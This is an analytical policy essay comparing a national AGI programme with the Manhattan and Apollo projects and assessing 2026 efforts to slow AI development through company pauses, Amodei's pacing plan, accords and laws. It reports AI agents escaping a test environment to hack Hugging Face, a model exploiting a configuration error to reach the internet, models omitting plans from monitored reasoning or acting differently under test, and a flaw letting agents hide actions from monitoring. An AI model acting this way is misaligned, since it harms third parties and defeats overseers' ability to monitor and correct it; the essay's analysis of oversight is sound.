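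The title of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* is misleading, because the administration has begun to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. The document calls Genesis the nation's flagship "SI-for-Science initiative", but it also applies the "SI" label to an order on data-centre permits and a competition in schools.

Genesis is a science programme, and in some ways it is closer to what Vannevar Bush wanted in 1945 than to the Manhattan Project under Groves. Officials choose the challenges, but researchers propose the projects and reviewers judge them on merit. A project on enzymes can succeed even if one on fusion fails. The most advanced AI models come from industrial partners, so the government is mostly using what companies have already built. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, told FedScoop that people overlook its focus on AI "for science, for engineering".

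The order could allow for a larger project. Trump also wrote of a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and he wanted the platform to be able to train large models. But a state project to build superintelligence would need a dedicated budget and team, and the awards so far have gone to particular problems in science and engineering.

### The best case for a state project

Kuiken argued that the United States must reach AGI first and should assume that China may be further ahead than anyone thinks, because waiting for the intelligence services to confirm it could take too long. History gives mixed support for this caution, since the Allies greatly overestimated the German bomb project and Groves greatly underestimated the Soviet one. Because both errors are harmful, Kuiken's argument supports better intelligence at least as much as it supports a race.

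Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that private companies could not protect their most valuable secrets from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command a superintelligence. He also thought that a country with a large lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment to make its system safe. This is the most attractive version of the proposal because it offers more control over the pace and use of the technology, as well as success in building it.

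Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, shares the worry about chief executives, though she thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and she sees a similar concentration of power when the head of an AI company decides to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. But a state project might only move that power from a chief executive to the president.

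The argument from a comfortable lead also depends on keeping secrets, which Los Alamos failed to do. Hatz summarises a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for work on safety. Another study she reviews, by Stafford and colleagues, finds that spending on safety in such races can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

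When Axios asked Kuiken about the risk that people would lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. His answer does not address that risk, though it is a reasonable view about who should own a system that obeys its owner.

### A goal without a finish line

Martin and Halina wrote their essay on the Manhattan comparison in 2019, before ChatGPT. They quote a former official of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to give a machine the competence of a three-year-old. Companies have since built systems that write working software and prove new mathematical results, without a state project. Some of the five differences that Martin and Halina found are therefore much weaker now, but others are not.

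The lack of a clear goal has changed least. They argued that researchers did not agree on what would count as AGI, whereas everyone at the first bomb test knew it had worked. Under the Commission's definition, a system as good as an ordinary professional in every field would meet the first half but fail the second, which requires it to beat the best people at everything. Current systems also beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. A contractor could plausibly announce AGI years before a sceptic accepted it, and there would be no event like the Moon landing to show Congress that the project had succeeded.

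A government could choose a narrower target, such as a system that does a software engineer's work for a month without help. Groves could have worked with a goal like that. But, as Martin and Halina point out, the case for AGI does not apply to a narrower system, so the government would have to justify that system's cost separately.

Genesis has a milder version of the same problem. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American research, but there is no agreed way to measure that. Publication counts would be a bad measure because AI makes papers much easier to write. The individual projects are easier to judge, since people can check, for example, whether a nuclear plant costs less to run.

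### How much of the science is known

Martin and Halina thought a crash programme for AI would be risky because nobody understood the principles of intelligence, while the bomb's designers could build on decades of physics. Nobody fully understands those principles today, but this has mattered less than Martin and Halina expected. Engineers similarly built useful steam engines before physicists could explain how they worked.

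What developers have instead is a set of empirical rules, called scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss *L*, which is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. When nothing else held the model back, the loss fell steadily with the computing *C* used to train it:

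*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, to 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, of its earlier value. The pattern held over a very wide range, so a company could predict part of the result before it paid for a larger model, while a funder in 2019 had much less evidence to use.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not which abilities it will have. In 1941 the MAUD committee could estimate how many kilograms of uranium a bomb needed, but nobody can calculate how much computing would produce AGI, or whether more computing is enough. Scaling laws also don't predict whether a more capable system will do what its operators want. Scientists therefore know considerably more about how to build such systems than about how to control them.

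Talent is also less concentrated than it was for the Manhattan Project, although this difference has partly weakened. In the 1930s many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States, and the war put most of the relevant ones to work on a single project. Many leading AI researchers now work for a handful of companies, but those companies compete with each other, and China has its own researchers. The American government has not brought even the American companies together. Anthropic, a leading developer, was among the first industrial partners of the Genesis Mission, but in March 2026 FedScoop found it missing from the list of collaborators, after a dispute with the Defense Department had led to a government-wide ban on its products.

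### Who would pay

Martin and Halina also thought that funding on the bomb project's scale would be very hard to secure in peacetime. They put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in present-day money and expected that AI might attract that much worldwide over several decades. Their estimate was far too low. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, or roughly $30 billion every fifteen days, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware that year.

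The Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year. If GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, the same share would be $128 billion.

| | Amount in 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Either project's peak share, applied to 2026 | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Capital spending planned by the four companies | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| First Genesis research offer | $293 million | Less than 0.001% |

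The companies' planned spending is between five and six times the peak share of either project. This overstates the comparison, because the money is private, the companies spend it worldwide, and some of it is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Still, the four companies would match either project's peak share if about 18 per cent of their spending ($128 billion of $725 billion) went on AI in the United States. The Genesis figure leaves out supercomputers and other costs. Even with October's $159 million added in full, the research awards equal less than six hours of the companies' planned spending.

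A shortage of money is a poor reason for a state project. Chessen and Martell suggest a programme on the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which they put at $100 billion a year, but they also expect that training a single model might cost that much by 2027.

The private effort lacks a single customer with a single goal. Rival AI companies try several approaches at once, as Groves did, but they keep their results from each other and repeat much of the same work. A government could in principle end this duplication, give one project priority access to chips and electricity, and accept delays that investors would not. But it would have to take over the companies or persuade them to merge their work, and neither Groves nor NASA had to do anything like that to an established industry.

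### How a rival would respond

Martin and Halina thought that fear of Hitler had driven the bomb project, and that no concern about AI was nearly as strong. This difference has narrowed too. American officials now speak openly of a race with China, and they have some evidence that China is a capable rival. A joint report of November 2026 found that Chinese models performed near the frontier and that American businesses already used them widely (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

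In the same report, the committee found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. This complicates the case for racing. If the committee is right, a faster American programme might also speed up China's, unless it kept its models from the public. But withholding them would conflict with the committee's wish for an American alternative to the cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

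Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), although they wanted the United States to stay competitive in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. They argued that China would probably try to stop such a project, first by spying and cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres, which are too large to hide. The plan, they said, assumes that China would do nothing while its rival built a weapon that could dominate it. They expected the threat of such attacks to deter both countries from trying for a monopoly, and called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction".

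*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against a race from its advocates' own premises. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that prospect would also give the losing country a strong reason to attack before the other finishes. A system that powerful would be very dangerous if its builders lost control of it, and it could let a small group in the winning country escape democratic limits. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do best if neither built it, provided each could trust the other. Their argument has the same form as the game in which building harms both countries.

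The prediction of sabotage has some precedent. Norwegian commandos wrecked a heavy-water plant in 1943 to hinder the German bomb project, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, despite von Neumann's advice. States have attacked the projects of weaker countries or of enemies they were already fighting, so covert interference between the United States and China seems much more likely than open attack.

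The milder claim, that declaring a goal leads a rival to adopt it, has better support. The Soviet government formally committed to a Moon landing more than three years after Kennedy announced one. An American AGI programme might have the same effect, although the companies' spending has probably alarmed the Chinese government already. An official programme would add a public statement that the American state itself meant to build AGI first.

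### Apollo or the electricity grid

Chessen and Martell accepted the need for a national programme but thought the Commission had picked the wrong model. They expected AGI to be useful across the whole economy, like electricity, rather than to work as a single decisive weapon. They argued that a secret military project would make the public distrust AGI, as the association with nuclear weapons had damaged nuclear power. It would also encourage a contest to build data centres and power stations, and China is very good at building both. They preferred an open, civilian programme like Apollo.

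Their criticism of the Manhattan model is persuasive, but their programme does not look much like Apollo. It would spread AI through society, develop uses in education and health, fund neglected research, improve safety, collect data, expand electricity supply and conduct diplomacy with China. Apollo's engineers could settle arguments by referring to a single goal, which would be much harder with seven. Most of the seven also resemble the civilian problems to which Apollo's methods transferred badly. Apollo was also less peaceful in spirit than they suggest, since its purpose was to beat the Soviet Union.

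Chessen and Martell suggest a better precedent in passing when they call for something like the agricultural extension offices that taught American farmers to use new methods. Those offices worked county by county for decades, with no deadline and no final product. If the House committee is right that China is gaining ground through cheap AI models that businesses find useful, advice and good products may help the United States more than being first to an ill-defined goal.

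Martin and Halina compare AI with the electricity grid. The grid grew piecemeal in private hands, people disagreed about its form and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. It resembles the present AI industry more than either crash programme does. But it is a poor guide to the dangers that advocates of a state project want to control, because AI systems might copy themselves or deceive inspectors, which electricity generators could not do.

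### What happens once it works

Martin and Halina accepted only one similarity, which was between the scientists. They expected AI researchers to have as little say over the use of their work as the bomb's builders had. Nothing since 2019 has weakened this point, and a state project would probably strengthen it by putting the researchers under officials and secrecy laws, as at Los Alamos.

Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objects on moral grounds. It treats the bomb project as a warning about what secrecy and national rivalry do to science, and argues that governments should instead work together to demilitarise technology. This argument would apply even to an AI programme that met every condition for technical success. But it gives little reason to think that a rival would join in, and the plans for international control of the bomb failed over this question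 in 1946.

Gibbons also points out that a bomb does its damage when a government uses it, while an AI model can do harm after its release, when individuals use it maliciously. The United States never had to decide whether to offer atomic bombs to the public, but a government that built AGI would have to decide who could use it. Keeping the system secret would reduce misuse but also withhold most of the economic benefit meant to justify the programme. Releasing it would bring that benefit, but would also give access to millions of users whom the government could not supervise closely.

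## Whether AI development can be slowed

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, halted or postponed some of their work for safety reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a legal limit on how fast AI companies, including his own, could move, and President Trump refused to slow the industry down. Most of these decisions are only weeks or months old, but they provide better evidence than existed before about whether the pace of advanced AI can be controlled.

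### Inevitable, negotiable or political

People who oppose a slowdown make two claims that are easy to confuse, that nobody can slow AI and that nobody should. Trump has made both. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), he maintains that AI development cannot be held back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is an argument about what a country would lose by slowing down. He would not need that argument if slowing down were impossible.

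Amodei thinks companies and governments can agree to develop AI more slowly. In January he described the period ahead as "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By November he was writing that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. These views are compatible because he thinks so many companies and countries can build powerful AI that one of them will, but that how carefully they build it is still undecided.

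Other critics reject the talk of inevitability altogether. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation can change which directions are. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast the whole industry should move.

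Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that even people who disagree about almost everything else describe the future of AI as fixed. They compared the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards regulators as an obstacle to progress; a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warning of human extinction; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms such as surveillance and bias. They examined each text for its picture of the future, its values, its view of science and the room it leaves for people to act. Andreessen expects abundance, MIRI catastrophe and DAIR deeper inequality. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each presents its own remedy as the only thing that could change the outcome.

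One text per group is a very small sample, and "deterministic" describes two of the groups poorly. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments agree to stop advanced AI development, but it would not ask them to stop if it thought disaster was inevitable. DAIR says that people can refuse to build something. The evidence better supports the finding that each group leaves its readers with very few acceptable remedies.

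Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. These strategies matter more than the manifestos because governments could act otherwise. But Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach officials, so they can't show that the language causes the inaction.

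*Why do we need social singularity?* borrows a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The metaphor works well for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, which he could make alone. When several rivals can develop a technology, one rival's restraint does not stop the others, so the metaphor works less well.

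### Amodei's speed limit

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none of the leading ones did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defends that refusal. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that one or two more years before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger. His argument about research is reasonable, but it runs into Collingridge's dilemma, because companies can now make better use of a pause but also have far more to lose from one.

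Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The other was an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to.

His September essay took up the phrase "pacing the frontier", the title of an open letter published that July. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, as some banks admit supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he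 thought companies should start setting standards together while the laws were being written.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Developers would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, though safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a reactor. A government agency could also block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no values for those levels.

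Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughable. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits at Amodei's proposed legal minimum would total 360 to 540 days.

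Häggström is right that a waiting period has little effect at present, but the effect grows as development speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 12 per cent to a generation that takes 120 days to develop, and would double the time if AI cut the work to 14 days. A wait of *w* days allows at most 365/*w* generations a year in which each model helps to build the next. That limit is 26 under Anthropic's rule and between four and six under the proposed law. The true delay would be shorter than these figures suggest, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

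In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi questions Amodei's opposition to a complete pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If every country joined the pause, only the first reason would disappear. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause in that case and, if not, to explain why he is so confident about safety. Without an answer, it is hard to tell how much of his opposition is about China.

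Some people in the industry think even the milder plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers, to end up writing the rules. The November plan would apply only to the leading developers, so small firms would avoid the cost of compliance, but the leading developers could still influence the regulator.

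### What the companies stopped

OpenAI acted first, pausing some work on a coming model called Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model over security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, links the slowdown to Astra and the Hugging Face attack. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on models meant for release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that this pause lasted two weeks and that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's September post "Path to Astra" says this run restarted on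 28 August.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A few days earlier, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its instructions in tests.

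Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In the autumn it took a larger step and delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied by January.

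| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Some riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
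| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days each time |

The companies imposed all of these halts on themselves and could end them whenever they chose. OpenAI's training pauses most resemble NASA's break in crewed flights after the Apollo fire of 1967, after which the programme still met its deadline. Such pauses are part of building something properly, so they show that managers can interrupt the work but not that they would give anything up.

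During its 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. They found software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which the company then fixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI kept training cut off from the internet when it resumed. A restriction on how the company trains its models therefore outlasted the pause. It is less clear whether the safeguards are good enough. In August OpenAI had relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* reports that company officials acknowledged open questions about this method, since a model may leave its plans out of that reasoning.

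Anthropic's delay in pretraining is the best candidate for restraint in the table. The company postponed something feasible and profitable before anything had gone wrong with it, and moved staff to security work, where they fixed more than 18,000 problems. But the delay had an end date, and Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, endorsed Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he nevertheless thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Withholding models would reduce misuse but would not limit self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day rule does address self-improvement, but only for two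 weeks at a time.

### Whether rivals followed

Amodei calls his theory of how restraint spreads a "race to the top". When people choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In one example of imitation, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within days to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, though not necessarily because of recruiting.

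Delays have not spread in the same way. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding its own work back. Amodei did not announce that delay until 30 November, so the releases do little to show that Google would have refused to match it. OpenAI's own incidents and tests prompted its pauses. Companies had little time to copy Anthropic's decision by early December, so the evidence shows only that they quickly adopted a measure that reduced their privacy and had not yet adopted one that slowed their work.

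Amodei wrote that American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay, which he called "very substantial", would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if Chinese companies kept the same pace.

Anthropic had already given way to this kind of pressure in February, when it dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has accepted a wait of 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. He says the company may lengthen its own wait, but the gap is roughly what one would expect if a company could accept only a little restraint alone and much more if its competitors were bound too.

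Money adds to the pressure not to slow down, though perhaps less directly than critics suppose. Reuters reported in August, from a single source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If the company postponed a model by six weeks, it would not lose that sum, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. It would risk losing them later if a rival's next model were better. The largest technology companies face a similar pressure because they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which will earn back their cost only if demand for AI keeps growing.

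Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November. Before the sale, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had pointed out that companies were warning about speed while asking investors for money to go faster. The shares fell below their original price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the six-week delay, then rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

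Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The American government would have to grant them, and its president does not want a slowdown.

Alberto thinks that settles the question, and compares the dispute to the one between Oppenheimer and Truman. The comparison is partly right, since in both cases people who understood the technology warned a president who was more afraid of a rival. But Oppenheimer's committee could only advise the government, which owned every laboratory that might have built a hydrogen bomb, whereas Amodei and Altman run the companies developing AI. They could have paused for two weeks or six without Trump's permission, though they would need his help to make anyone else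 do the same.

### An accord, a task force and a few laws

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to appoint an internal team and the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls, and the board committee's first meeting, are due by 31 January 2027.

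None of the accord's promises limits the pace of development. They cover how companies monitor their models, including whether the models get into computer systems unexpectedly, as OpenAI's did in July. The promises could still matter, because a company with a competent auditor should learn sooner of any reasons to pause. But nobody can enforce the accord, and the companies have until 2027 to meet most of its terms.

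In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. But its stated purpose is to coordinate the government's work so that the United States stays ahead in AI, which makes it unlikely to slow development.

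Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Amodei welcomed the agreement, but it resembles the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis more than an arms treaty. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's own plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the American companies slow down. The Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan to control the atomic bomb on similar grounds.

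The binding laws mostly require developers to provide information. Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the definition of an incident so uncertain that companies may not know what to report. OpenAI did not report an incident involving the software library RubyGems and has not said whether it reported another in Australia. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a dangerous model in Europe but has no power over training in California.

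Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several state bills with the European law and finds that they broadly agree on what to regulate but differ on definitions and scope. Such differences have often been enough to stop legislation. The required paperwork can also become a formality; thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California and kept a separate policy of its own.

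A federal law could go further, and the companies have proposed their own versions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal and found that its most developed part was preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules. The proposal was much vaguer about measurement methods, thresholds and the institutions that would carry out assessments. Amodei wants a federal law that lets states be stricter, but his thresholds are equally undefined. Congress would have to decide what level of ability is dangerous before anyone could enforce a limit on it.

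### Whether the winner would be in danger

In the rivalry game, a country has less reason to cheat on an agreement if the technology might harm whoever builds it. Advocates of a slowdown often say that AI differs from the atomic bomb in this way. Being the only country with the bomb made a country safer from its enemies, but the only country with superintelligence might lose control of it.

The builders of the atomic bomb also had to consider whether it would kill them. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, killing everyone. The project continued after his colleagues, chiefly Hans Bethe, calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. They could calculate this because they understood the relevant physics fairly well. Nobody can make a comparable calculation about a future AI system, so the danger to its builder remains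 a matter of judgement.

The events of 2026 support part of the claim. AI agents acted outside their instructions while a company was trying to test them safely. But most of the harm fell on others. Hugging Face suffered the break-in, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer that bears only a fraction of the damage has less reason to hold back than if it bore all of it. Amodei himself also describes the damage as minimal. His fear that a similar group of agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months is a forecast, which people will be able to check by September 2027.

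What rivals believe about the danger of AI matters as much as the danger itself, and influential people disagree about it. Trump says that winning is what counts. Häggström thinks the danger is so great that only a full stop would do. Amodei is in between, because he thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. If he is right, a careful winner might be quite safe, so a country that trusts itself to be careful still has a reason to come first. His warning about authoritarian states makes sense on this assumption, but the assumption also weakens the argument that shared danger will bring rivals together, because each may think that only the other would lose control.

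AI also lacks a single step that everyone can see is dangerous. In 1949 the United States had to decide whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb. A developer today decides whether to train a model slightly better than the last one, which was useful and did not cause a catastrophe. Even a government that believed in the danger could reasonably think it would come only with a later model. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would convince the company.

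### What inspectors would have to detect

A very large training run is the easiest thing to find. President Biden's order of 2023, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report any run that used more than 10^26 operations. Suppose that an advanced chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. With 100,000 chips it would last 29 days and use as much electricity as a small city, which satellites and power companies would notice. With 10,000 chips it would take nearly ten months in a much less conspicuous building. A cheater can therefore trade speed for secrecy, but giving up speed defeats much of the purpose of cheating in a race.

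This kind of monitoring becomes less effective over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, inspectors would have to lower the threshold to roughly 10^25 within two years to catch models of the same ability, and many more companies would have to report. Amodei prefers limits on ability to limits on computing. Limits on ability would avoid this problem, but inspectors would have to test a model to learn what it can do, whereas they can count chips from outside. A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

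A waiting period is harder still to check. An inspector would need to know whether researchers had used a new model to improve its successor during the first 60 days, and the evidence would be on the company's own computers. Amodei's plan therefore relies heavily on embedded evaluators, who could read the records and talk to staff. METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic admitted in October, soon published a useful finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised, partly because an outsider with an employee's access also sees trade secrets.

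Even a company that wants to comply may not know everything its systems do. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October.

The difficulty is much greater between the United States and China, since neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its best laboratories' records. An agreement modelled on the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered only what each side could detect from a distance, could limit the largest training runs. But it would not cover what companies do with a finished model inside their own buildings, which is where self-improvement happens.
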